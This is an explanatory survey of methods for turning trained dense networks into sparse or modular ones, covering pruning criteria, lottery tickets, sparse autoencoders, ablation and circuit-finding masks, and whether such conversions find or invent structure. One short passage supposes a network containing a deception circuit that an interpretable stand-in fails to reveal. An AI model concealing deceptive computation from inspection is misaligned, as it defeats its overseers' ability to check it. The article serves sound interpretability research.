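# Turning trained dense neural networks into sparse or modular ones, and whether the structure was there before

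## What it means to make a trained network sparse or modular

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a body of data. Most networks now in use are dense, meaning that nearly every weight is nonzero and is used in the calculation for every input. Dense networks run well on current hardware, but they are hard to understand because people can rarely tell what a small part does.

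Researchers have looked for ways to convert a trained dense network into a sparse one, which has fewer connections, or a modular one, which has separable parts that each do one job. Some want a smaller or faster program and care only that the answers stay the same. Others work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations by which a network produces its behaviour. They want to learn how the original network works, so their conversions have to preserve more than the answers.

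### The parts of a network

A neuron, or hidden unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the weights between one layer and the next form a matrix with one entry per connection. Two such matrices with a layer of neurons between them make a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also known as a feed-forward layer.

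Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design that alternates MLPs with a second kind of component, attention. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a list of numbers for each token from the first layer to the last. That running list is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, give the arithmetic of one layer, leaving out a rescaling step:

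h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each component adds its output to the running total, so it can affect any later component, even one many layers on. This makes it harder to divide a transformer into natural parts.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head gives that token and every earlier one a positive number, with the numbers summing to one. It then averages information from those tokens, weighted by these numbers, and adds the result to the residual stream. The full table of numbers is the head's attention pattern. This pattern changes with every input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed once training ends.

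### Why dense networks are hard to read

Some neurons roughly stand for one concept. Many others respond strongly to several concepts with nothing obvious in common, so a label for such a neuron explains little.

The leading explanation for why each neuron takes part in several features is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations that tracks some concept. With two neurons, that space is a plane, in which only two directions can be exactly perpendicular, but three features fit if they point 120 degrees apart. If one of them is active at strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, so the network recovers the right answer. If two are active together at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both strengths come out at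 half their true value. Superposition works as long as few features are active at once. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can be nearly perpendicular, and the interference between any two is much smaller.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe superposition as the idea that a dense network approximates the computations of a much larger, untangled sparse network. On that view, there is a sparse structure to recover, even though inspecting single neurons would not reveal it. But the view is not established for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several roles don't prove superposition, since they can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons. They add that methods built to undo superposition can return interpretable features even when there was no superposition.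 An interpretable result therefore doesn't prove that the structure was there before.

### Kinds of sparsity, and the size of a module

Weight sparsity means that most entries of the weight matrices are zero. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained from scratch, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Activation sparsity means that most neurons or features are zero on any one input, though the active ones may differ between inputs. A layer can have sparse activations without sparse weights. For example, a mixture-of-experts layer replaces one MLP with several smaller ones, the experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Most of the layer is unused for any one token, but Gao and colleagues count it as weight-dense because almost all its weights are nonzero. Attention sparsity means that most entries of the attention pattern are zero, so each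 token draws on only a few others.

None of these guarantees a readable network. Barez and colleagues describe an early attempt that used an activation function to make strongly active neurons suppress the others. More neurons came to represent single concepts, but the suppressed neurons still each carried many features at low magnitude, and a later rescaling step amplified those features again.

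Pruning is the deletion of parts from a trained network. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights wherever they lie, and structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. A network can lose most of its weights to unstructured pruning and run no faster, because graphics processors do most of their arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers and scattered zeros break up the blocks. For Nvidia's H100 chip, Gao and colleagues cite about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply such blocks and about 60 trillion in everything else. Someone pruning a network to understand it must choose between fine cuts, which leave many small pieces, and coarse cuts, which leave a few large pieces that may each do several jobs.

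The choice of unit also affects whether a network looks modular. A module is a group of weights or neurons that does one job fairly independently of the rest, and the overlap of two modules is the share of weights or neurons they have in common. A circuit is the subset of parts and connections said to produce one behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. The circuits of different tasks shared most of their members when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but only closely related tasks overlapped when the units were single MLP neurons. Because the networks were the same in both cases, a claim that a network is modular means little unless it specifies the unit.

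### Five ways to convert a network

A network with three hidden units can illustrate each kind of conversion and is small enough to check by hand. Each unit receives the same number x and computes ReLU(x). The activations are h1, h2 and h3, and the network outputs h1 + h2 − h3, which equals ReLU(x) for every x. At x = 2, for example, the output is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2.

Deleting parts of a trained network makes it sparser. Without h2 and h3, the network outputs h1, which matches the original exactly for every x. Deleting h1 and h3 instead leaves h2, which also matches exactly. A mask is a list of zeros and ones that marks which parts stay, and researchers often use an optimiser to search for the mask that keeps one chosen behaviour. The remaining weights keep their trained values. In a deeper network, though, the remaining neurons receive different inputs because some of the neurons that fed them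 are gone, so a neuron may do a different job even though its weights haven't changed.

**Grouping parts.** One can call h1 the working unit and group h2 and h3 as a pair that cancels. This changes no weights, so the original network stays intact. Nothing in the network favours this grouping over one with h2 as the working unit and h1 and h3 as the cancelling pair. The network's behaviour can get worse only when someone uses the grouping to cut connections between groups or to run only some of the groups on each input.

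A network's weights can be rewritten as a sum of components. For example, the three output weights (1, 1, −1) equal (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, −1). The sum reproduces the original network as long as every component stays switched on. Infinitely many other sums do too, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual rule is to choose simple components, only a few of which matter on any one input. How well this works depends on whether that rule suits the network.

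Further training uses the original weights only as a starting point. Suppose training reduces the sum of the absolute values of the three output weights while keeping the output fixed. Gradient descent from (1, 1, −1) leads to (½, ½, 0), where the sum has fallen from 3 to its minimum of 1. The output no longer depends on h3, and h1 and h2 now produce it together with weights of ½ instead of 1. How much of the original network survives depends on how far the weights moved, which can't be determined from matching outputs.

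**Training a student** means training a new network to imitate the old one. In this example, a single ReLU unit would do so perfectly. The student keeps none of the original's weights, but its internal activations can correspond to the original's if it is trained for that. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse student together with bridges, which are learned maps that translate between its activations and those of a dense network at each layer.

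### Removing a part to see what it does

Researchers find out what a part contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with another value and observing how the output changes. The result depends considerably on the replacement value. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation uses its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation uses its value on a different input.

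Suppose x takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often in the three-unit network, so that each unit's average activation is 2. At x = 2, zero ablation of h3 raises the output from 2 to 4. Mean ablation leaves the output at 2, as though the unit did nothing, because h3 already equals its average. Resampling h3 from another input gives an output of 4 if that input is x = 0, and 0 if it is x = 4.

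Results on real networks also depend on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examines a well-known circuit that a small language model uses to identify which of two people in a sentence is the indirect object. The circuit scored consistently lower under resampling than under mean ablation, and its score under mean ablation rose with the size of the dataset used to compute the mean. An online replication of the work by Gao and colleagues, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reports that zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same accuracy. Its author chose zero ablation for that reason, but later wondered whether the larger circuits had been more faithful to the model. Zero may be a value that a neuron never takes in normal operation. Mean ablation is milder, but it removes variation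 that the rest of the network might depend on, as Gao and colleagues concede about their own use of it.

Two standard tests of a circuit use ablation. A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour persists when everything else is ablated, and necessary if ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour. The unit h1 passes both tests under zero ablation, because it gives the right output alone, and without it the output is h2 − h3, which is always 0. The unit h2 also passes both, so two incompatible accounts of the same network pass the tests.

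As a control, Li and Subramani also ablate a random set of other parts, matched in number and kind, and credit a circuit only with the damage beyond what that causes. By that measure h1 does not stand out, because removing h2 or h3 also makes the output wrong for every positive x. A reader's comment on the replication proposes a stricter test, ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the parts that supposedly don't matter. Otherwise, the commenter warns, in a large network one can pick important parts whose removals happen to cancel. If h1 were the whole mechanism, removing h2, h3 or both would leave the output unchanged. Removing both does, but at x = 2 removing only h2 gives 0 and removing only h3 gives 4.

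### Found or made

Behavioural fidelity is agreement between the outputs of the converted network and those of the original. Mechanistic faithfulness is agreement between their internal computations. In the tiny network example, the version that keeps only h1 has perfect behavioural fidelity because its output matches the original's for every number. But it is not mechanistically faithful, because the original has three active units, one of which subtracts. Testing more inputs would not reveal this difference.

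The literature's vocabulary blurs this distinction. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives the usual definition, under which a circuit is faithful if one can ablate all the connections outside it without changing the model's performance on the task. This is a form of behavioural fidelity, and h1 satisfies it. The essay *how far can observation take us* uses the more careful term "observational faithfulness" for identical outputs on every input in a domain, and discusses whether that is enough to pick out the right explanation.

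Any sparse or modular form of a trained network raises the question of whether the conversion found the structure in the original or created it. Training for sparsity can itself create structure. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he labels preliminary and low in confidence, Olah (2025) started from a network that computes absolute values with two ReLU units for each input number. He trained a sparse replacement to predict the network's outputs from its inputs, and it recovered exactly those units. When he repeated one particular input so that it made up about 5% of the training data, the replacement added a unit, absent from the original, that responded to that one input and produced the whole answer. Training rewarded having few active units, and this memorising unit handled the repeated input with fewer than the original method needed.

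Olah sees a limit to how much such a replacement can differ from the original. Two sorting programs may use different algorithms and return the same list, but if they also had to agree on the contents of memory after every step, they would probably be the same program. By that argument, a conversion that has to match the original layer by layer deserves more trust than one that matches only the final output, though how much more depends on what the method lets each layer do. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines sparse replacements whose units can contribute to several later layers at once. In a toy model with a known mechanism, such replacements could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts while still matching the model's behaviour.

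The distinction matters little to someone who wants a smaller program, but it matters more in a safety inspection. Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who search an interpretable stand-in for the original network, looking for circuits that produce deception, and find none. If the stand-in computes its answers differently, the original may still contain such a circuit.

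## Whether ordinary pruning makes a network easier to understand

Most pruning research aims to compress a model while keeping its answers nearly the same. Pruning could still make the network easier to understand as a by-product. A network with a tenth of its original connections has fewer to trace, and the deleted weights might have been clutter around a simpler mechanism.

### What the pruning criteria optimise

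Magnitude pruning deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values, either layer by layer or across the whole network. For a given number of deletions, this minimizes the sum of the squared deleted weights, but it doesn't account for the size of the inputs those weights multiply. This is a serious weakness in large language models, where a few inputs are about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere.

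Wanda, a method that Sun, Liu and colleagues introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), corrects for this with a different score:

score = |weight| × norm of its input

The norm is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over a sample of text. Wanda ranks the weights that feed one neuron, which form one row of the weight matrix, and deletes the same share from every row. Here is a row with four inputs:

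| Input | Weight | Norm of input | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | −0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 |
| D | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |

If half the weights are removed, magnitude pruning keeps A and B, while Wanda keeps B and C. For a token whose four inputs are 1, 2, 10 and 3, the full row gives 0.8 − 1 + 2 + 0.3 = 2.1. The row gives −0.2 after magnitude pruning and 1.0 after Wanda, so Wanda stays closer to the original output.

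Keeping C and D would be closer still, at 2.3, because the deleted contributions of A and B nearly cancel. Wanda misses this pair because it scores each weight separately. SparseGPT, an earlier and slower method, accounts for how inputs vary together and approximately minimises the change in the layer's output. It also adjusts the surviving weights. But the pair that best preserves the output leaves out two inputs that each had a considerable effect, so a better match to the output can be a worse description of the original computation.

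Sun and colleagues tested the methods on LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.0% accuracy on seven tasks. With half its weights deleted, it scored 46.9% under magnitude pruning, 54.2% under Wanda and 54.9% under SparseGPT. The 65-billion-parameter model lost only 0.3 points under Wanda. Because Wanda leaves the surviving weights untouched, Sun and colleagues suggest that large language models contain effective sparse subnetworks with their original weights. But neurons in later layers now receive different inputs, and task accuracy measures only the model's behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the dense model used this subnetwork to produce its answers.

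Later refinements such as *Wanda++* (2025), which adds gradient information to the score, are also compression methods. None of these criteria measures whether the remaining parts are understandable.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Heavily pruned networks usually need more training to regain their accuracy. In iterative pruning, researchers train a network, delete the smallest weights, retrain and repeat. If they delete 20% of the remaining weights each time, 16.8% of the original weights are left after eight rounds.

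In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin pruned a trained network, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training (known as rewinding), and then trained the sparse network alone. It reached similar accuracy to the original network in a similar number of steps. They proposed that a randomly initialised dense network already contains such a subnetwork, which they called a "winning ticket".

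This claim is about which sparse networks can learn a task, not how the trained dense network works. Rewinding discards the trained weights, so the sparse network has to learn its computation again. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, examined what carries over from the dense network to the retrained one. They used small networks, mostly with 16 or 32 hidden neurons, that evaluate logical formulas and whose weights one can translate into readable patterns. In their main example, the dense network was 97.8% accurate. Keeping only the largest quarter of its trained weights cut accuracy to 72.5%, while rewinding and retraining that quarter brought it to 96.3%. The retrained network often used the same kind of pattern for a given part of the formula, but on a different neuron.

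Part of the effect also came from the mask itself. When Bebchuk and Shavit applied it to the random initial weights, the network reached 85.6% accuracy before any retraining and had more of the readable patterns than it did without the mask. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) describes a similar effect in image networks, where some neurons responded to simple concepts such as colours immediately after pruning and rewinding. Rewinding had reset their remaining weights to random values, so the choice of which weights to delete had probably made these neurons readable. The mask carried information from training because it came from a trained network, but the arrangement itself was new.

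### Pruned image networks

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, tested whether deleting surplus weights makes neurons more interpretable. They pruned ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, by 20% at a time, rewinding to an early point in training after each round. To measure interpretability, they used images in which people had labelled the pixels that show particular colours, textures, objects or scenes. They compared the regions where each neuron was most active with each labelled region. A neuron counted as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of the area the two regions covered together.

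Among 2,048 units in the later layers, the number of interpretable ones stayed roughly constant until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined gradually along with accuracy. It never rose, which counts against the idea that removing surplus weights reveals more interpretable units. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those, or a little over half of the original group, still tracked the same concept. However, the test scores units one at a time, so it would miss any improvement in how easy the connections between them are to follow.

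A pruned network can also behave differently from the original when their average accuracy is similar. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 at each of several pruning levels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With half the weights removed, average accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but for 170 classes the change in accuracy differed significantly from the average change. At 90% pruning, average accuracy was 72.6% and 637 classes differed in this way.

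Hooker and colleagues then looked for images on which the most common prediction of the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, these made up about 10% of the test images. Many were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly. People judged 59% of them to show several objects, compared with 40% of other images. Because Hooker and colleagues removed weights gradually during training, their results compare separately trained groups of networks, not one trained network before and after pruning. The results still show that average accuracy is a weak test of whether a pruned network behaves like an unpruned one.

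Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) found similar results with medical images. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, they compared four pruning methods at sparsity levels up to 95%. Accuracy generally fell earlier and further for rarer conditions than for common ones. The reliability of explanations of the networks' predictions depended mainly on the pruning method, and gradient-based methods preserved it better under heavy pruning.

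### Pruned language models

Studies of language models mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to measure how easy a model is to understand. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature and interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it.

An SAE trained on the dense network can do worse on the pruned one either because the pruned network has worse features or because its features are just as good but no longer fit the old SAE. Telling these explanations apart requires, at a minimum, training a new SAE on the pruned network.

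Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, studied only whether old SAEs still fit. They kept published SAEs fixed while pruning four models with between 70 million and 9 billion parameters, deleting 25%, 40% or 50% of the weights. They also derived an upper bound on the SAE's error after pruning. The bound depends on the SAE's original error, on how sharply its output responds to changes in its input, and on a quantity they call perturbation energy:

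ε² = average of ‖ΔW x‖²

Here ΔW is the change in a layer's weights and x is the layer's input, so ε² is the average squared change in the layer's output. For the token in the four-input example, the squared change is 2.3² = 5.29 under magnitude pruning and 1.1² = 1.21 under Wanda. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the measured averages were 47.1 under magnitude pruning, 21.2 under Wanda and 20.7 under SparseGPT.

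With half of that model's weights deleted, the SAEs scored as follows, averaged over all layers. Higher is better in every row.

| Measure | Dense | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance reproduced | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Removing a misleading correlation | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Removing one concept and sparing others | 0.0450 | 0.0131 | 0.0330 | 0.0325 |

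The last two rows show how switching off SAE features affects small classifiers that detect concepts in the activations. Magnitude pruning lowered the reconstruction score by 10% but lowered the score for removing a single concept by about 70%, so an SAE can still reproduce activations fairly well when its features have become much less useful for interventions.

On average, magnitude pruning scored worse than the pruning methods that take account of activations. Gupte and colleagues claim that it did the most damage on every measure in every layer, but their layer-by-layer results contradict this. In layer 22, for example, the score for removing a misleading correlation was higher after magnitude pruning (0.442) than after Wanda (0.385) or in the dense model (0.404).

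An earlier study, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, did include new SAEs trained on the pruned models. It used Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, and the new SAEs were at best slightly better than the old ones. One test on Gemma replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and a score of 1 meant that the model's predictions did not change. The old SAE scored 0.852 and the new one 0.824. Moderate pruning with Wanda therefore seems to leave old SAEs usable, although similar scores don't establish that the features are equally readable.

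### Whether the features survive

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained SAEs on dense and pruned versions of Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then compared the features. They pruned the models with magnitude pruning or Wanda at levels between 20% and 60%. They counted a dense feature as surviving if it and a feature from the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

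After half of Llama's weights were deleted, 71% of its features survived with Wanda and 51% with magnitude pruning. After 60% of Gemma 3's weights were deleted, 17% survived with Wanda and 1% with magnitude pruning. Rarely active features survived far more often than common ones. When Wanda deleted half of Llama's weights, for instance, 91% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 23% of the most frequent fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning destroys generic features and preserves specialised ones.

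The SAEs themselves may account for much of this pattern. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model with different random seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched, even though the model had not changed. They argue that the much higher match between dense and pruned models shows they are measuring real effects of pruning. But the SAEs in those comparisons appear to share a random seed, so their features would start in the same directions. A rarely active feature gets few training updates, so it might stay near its starting direction in both SAEs and be counted as surviving pruning for that reason alone. Comparing dense and pruned models using SAEs with different seeds would test this explanation. Matches still fall under heavier pruning, which suggests that the activations changed.

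Whether a feature survived pruning also had little to do with how important it was. Borobia and colleagues ablated the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time, and the two groups' average effects on the model's output differed by at most 1.2%.

A good SAE fit also doesn't show that the pruned model still works. When Wanda deleted half of Gemma 3's weights, perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text, rose from 64 to 34,020, so the model had essentially stopped predicting language. Yet a published SAE trained on the dense model left only 2.4% of the activation variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. New SAEs fitted better as the model broke down, leaving 36.7% unexplained in the dense model and 24.1% after Wanda had deleted 60% of its weights. In Llama, which Wanda damaged much less, the unexplained share rose only slightly,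 from 35.6% in the dense model to 37.6% with half the weights deleted. These results don't clearly show that pruning made features better or worse.

### A reported collapse of interpretability

In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) make the much stronger claim that interpretability collapses under extreme sparsification and that the collapse is intrinsic to the process. Their network compresses and reconstructs simple synthetic images, either grey shapes (the dSprites dataset) or coloured three-dimensional scenes (Shapes3D). They attached an SAE with 8,192 units and, over 50 passes through the training data, cut the number of units that could be active on one input from 500 to 50.

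They called a unit dead if it was active on fewer than one input in a thousand. The share of dead units rose from 1.2% to 34.4% on dSprites and from 4.8% to 62.7% on Shapes3D. With a penalty on activity instead of a fixed limit, the final shares were 41.7% and 90.6%. Another 100 passes at the 50-unit limit revived almost none of the units on dSprites and about 3% on Shapes3D.

Roy and colleagues changed activation sparsity in this experiment and deleted no weights. The dead units also belong to the SAE used for measurement. The average unit is active on 6.1% of inputs when 500 of 8,192 units are active at a time, but on only 0.6% when 50 are, which is much closer to the 0.1% threshold for counting as dead. Lowering the limit on active units could therefore be enough to push many units below the threshold. Roy and colleagues also cite reports of dead units in SAEs trained on ordinary dense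 language models.

Other measurements also suggest that the image network stayed largely intact. Its reconstruction error was stable, and a measure of how separately it encoded properties such as shape and position was mostly stable too. This is what one would expect if the network kept its information while the SAE used less of its dictionary, though Roy and colleagues call it a paradox. Their count of units specialised for one property is unreliable, because one table gives 1,188 for dSprites at the 50-unit limit and another gives 328.

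The image network continued training alongside the SAE, so the limit may have changed the image network's features too. A control that freezes the original image network and trains a new SAE on it with the same 50-unit limit could separate the two effects. If a similar share of units died, the collapse would be a property of the SAE.

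## Learning a mask that keeps one behaviour

The pruning methods in the previous section aim to preserve everything a network can do. A researcher who wants to explain a single behaviour can delete far more. For example, a language model may need only a small part of its network to choose between "he" and "she" after a name. Deleting the rest might let the researcher see how that part makes the choice.

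Testing every subset of a network's parts is impossible, since even 300 parts have about 10⁹⁰ subsets. Researchers instead freeze the weights and train a mask with gradient descent.

### How mask training works

Researchers first choose a task, usually a set of prompts with known answers, and decide what kind of part to keep or remove. The parts can be single weights, neurons, attention heads or the connections between components. Each part gets a gate z, which is 1 when open and 0 when closed:

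gated activation = z × original activation + (1 − z) × replacement

The replacement may be zero, the part's average activation, or its activation on a different prompt. Training then adjusts the gates to minimise this quantity:

loss = task error + λ × number of open gates

The constant λ sets how much extra error is acceptable for removing one part. Some methods measure the error against the correct answers. Others use the KL divergence, which measures how far the gated network's output probabilities are from the original's. The KL divergence is better for explaining the original network, because scoring against the correct answers rewards a mask for fixing the original's mistakes.

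For example, the three-unit network from the first section outputs h1 + h2 − h3. With zero as the replacement, the gated network outputs (z1 + z2 − z3) × ReLU(x). If x is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 equally often, the mean squared error is 6 × (z1 + z2 − z3 − 1)². With λ = 1, the loss is 3 when all the gates are open, 6 when all are closed, and 1 when only h1 or only h2 is open. Training should end with only h1 or only h2 open, but the loss doesn't determine which.

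ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), removes connections one at a time. It works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose removal raises the KL divergence by less than a threshold. Closing any one gate of the full three-unit network raises the squared error from 0 to 6, so a similar search using squared error would remove nothing unless its threshold was above 6. Mask training adjusts all the gates at once, so it can close h2 and h3 together.

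Gradient descent cannot train a gate that is either on or off. A small change in the parameter behind the gate almost never switches it, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. Letting z take any value between 0 and 1 provides a gradient, but training can then stop with h1 and h2 each about half open and h3 closed. The output is nearly right in that state, but rounding both gates up roughly doubles it and rounding both down removes it.

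Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used a random gate called the hard concrete gate. At every training step, the computer draws a new random number u between 0 and 1 for each gate and calculates:

s = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + θ) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here θ is the gate's trainable parameter, β is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The second line stretches s slightly and clips it, so z is exactly 0 when s is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when s is above 11/12. With β = 2/3 and θ = 0, the gate is fully closed 17% of the time, fully open 17% of the time and partly open the rest of the time. At θ = 3, it is fully open 80% of the time and fully closed 1% of the time.

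The probability that a gate is not fully closed changes smoothly with θ, so the sum of these probabilities can replace the count of open gates in the loss. The randomness also discourages half-open gates, because if h1 and h2 both varied around ½, their sum would fluctuate from step to step and the output would often be wrong.

Gao and colleagues instead use a gate that is always exactly 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its parameter. This step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so they approximate the gradient by using the slope of a sigmoid. They also keep every parameter between −1 and 1. At the setting where they began tuning, the sigmoid's slope at either limit is still 79% of its maximum, so a closed gate keeps receiving a gradient and can reopen.

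### What three methods gate

Cao and colleagues developed subnetwork probing to find out what BERT, an early language model from Google, encodes about grammar. The usual approach is to train a small extra network on a model's activations and see whether it can predict, for example, each word's part of speech, but a capable extra network may learn the task itself. Cao and colleagues instead trained a mask that sets some of BERT's weights to zero, together with a simple output layer. They tried gates for single weights, neurons and whole matrices, and used one gate per neuron by default. They kept λ at zero for the first quarter of training and then raised it gradually, so the mask learned the task before it had to shrink.

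Conmy and colleagues turned this into a method for finding circuits by making three changes. They removed the trained output layer, trained the mask to match the original model's output probabilities, and set each closed part's activation to its value on an altered prompt instead of to zero. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses the random gate to search for subnetworks, and rounds each gate to 0 or 1 after training.

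Edge pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues presented in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), gates the connections between components. This allows finer cuts than removing whole attention heads, because a head can keep its effect on one later component and lose its effect on another. In an ordinary transformer, though, all components at the same depth read the same running total from the residual stream. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore store every component's output separately and compute a different total for each reader:

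input to component i = sum over earlier components j of (zⱼᵢ × yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) × ỹⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the output of component j on the actual prompt and ỹⱼ is its output on an altered prompt, such as one with a different name. The gates are hard concrete gates, and the loss is the KL divergence plus a penalty for missing a target sparsity that rises during training. High sparsity was hard to reach with these gates alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a gate for each component's whole output, which lets training remove many connections at once.

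Bhaskar and colleagues compared edge pruning with ACDC on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to identify the indirect object. With 200 examples and 96.6% of the connections removed, the KL divergence was 0.25 for edge pruning and 0.92 for ACDC. Edge pruning took 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours. Edge pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million connections. The task was to evaluate logical expressions after seeing three worked examples, and a circuit of 1,464 connections was 87.25% accurate, compared with 89.25% for the full model. But the circuit and the full model gave the same answer on only 91.25% of the prompts, so they disagreed more often than the small difference in accuracy suggests. The circuit was still too large to understand in full, and Bhaskar and colleagues offer only a hypothesis about one pair of attention heads in it.

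Gao and colleagues gate much smaller parts: single neurons, single channels within an attention head, and single positions where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The same mask applies to every token of every prompt. Each task has two possible answers, such as closing a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. They look for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

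| | Cao and colleagues | Bhaskar and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a gate controls | A weight, a neuron's weights or a matrix | A connection between components | A neuron, attention channel, or residual-stream read or write |
| Replacement when closed | Zero | Activation on an altered prompt | Average activation over the training text |
| Error | Against correct labels | KL divergence from the original | Against correct answers |
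| Gate during training | Random, sometimes partly open | Random, sometimes partly open | Always 0 or 1, with a substitute slope |
| Control of size | Penalty on the expected number of open gates | Penalty for missing a target | Penalty on the number of open gates |

The choice of replacement activations affects which parts a circuit can leave out. When Gao and colleagues used activations from a paired prompt, as in edge pruning, they reached good scores much more easily, but the circuits were less complete. In one of their tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a part that copies the name has much the same activation on each. Closing its gate therefore changes almost nothing, and the mask drops a step the model needs. With average activations, closing the gate does change the result, because the name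 varies from pair to pair.

After training, Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the circuit's output scores to improve its probabilities, though they say it is unclear whether this is principled. They tune the settings with 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. These steps help find a small circuit that performs well, but they don't check whether it works the way the original does.

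### Different masks for the same behaviour

Masks trained for the same behaviour from different starting points can keep different connections, so a mask may not pick out the one mechanism behind that behaviour. Bhaskar and colleagues trained masks for three tasks from 12 random starting points each. The resulting circuits for a task were almost equally sparse and matched the model's output about equally well, but for most pairs of circuits, the connections found in both made up 50% to 70% of those found in either. If the two circuits are the same size, each lacks 18% to 33% of the other's connections. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some connections may be vital and others redundant.

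They also checked whether the connections in a circuit matter to the full model by removing each one from the circuit and, separately, from the model. Whenever removal had a large effect on the model, it also had a large effect on the circuit. Removing some connections affected the circuit but not the model, possibly because the full model contains backups that the mask had deleted. However, they tested only connections already in the circuit, so the check could not reveal important connections that the mask had missed. They advise researchers to check any finding on the full model.

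### Masks over random weights

Masks also work on untrained networks, where there is no learned mechanism to find. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) took a mask from lottery ticket experiments, which keeps the weights that end up largest after training, and applied it to the network's initial random weights without further training. The network classified nearly 40% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with about 10% by guessing. A mask that kept only large weights whose sign had not changed during training raised this to about 80%.

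Those masks carried information from a trained network. Zhou and colleagues then trained masks directly on the random weights, giving each weight an adjustable probability of being kept. The masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy on the digits and 65.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 97.7% and 75.4% when the same networks' weights were trained in the ordinary way. Scaling up the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones narrowed the gap. In a deeper network, masked random weights reached 76.3% on the photographs, compared with 78.3% for trained weights. They conclude that masking is a form of training.

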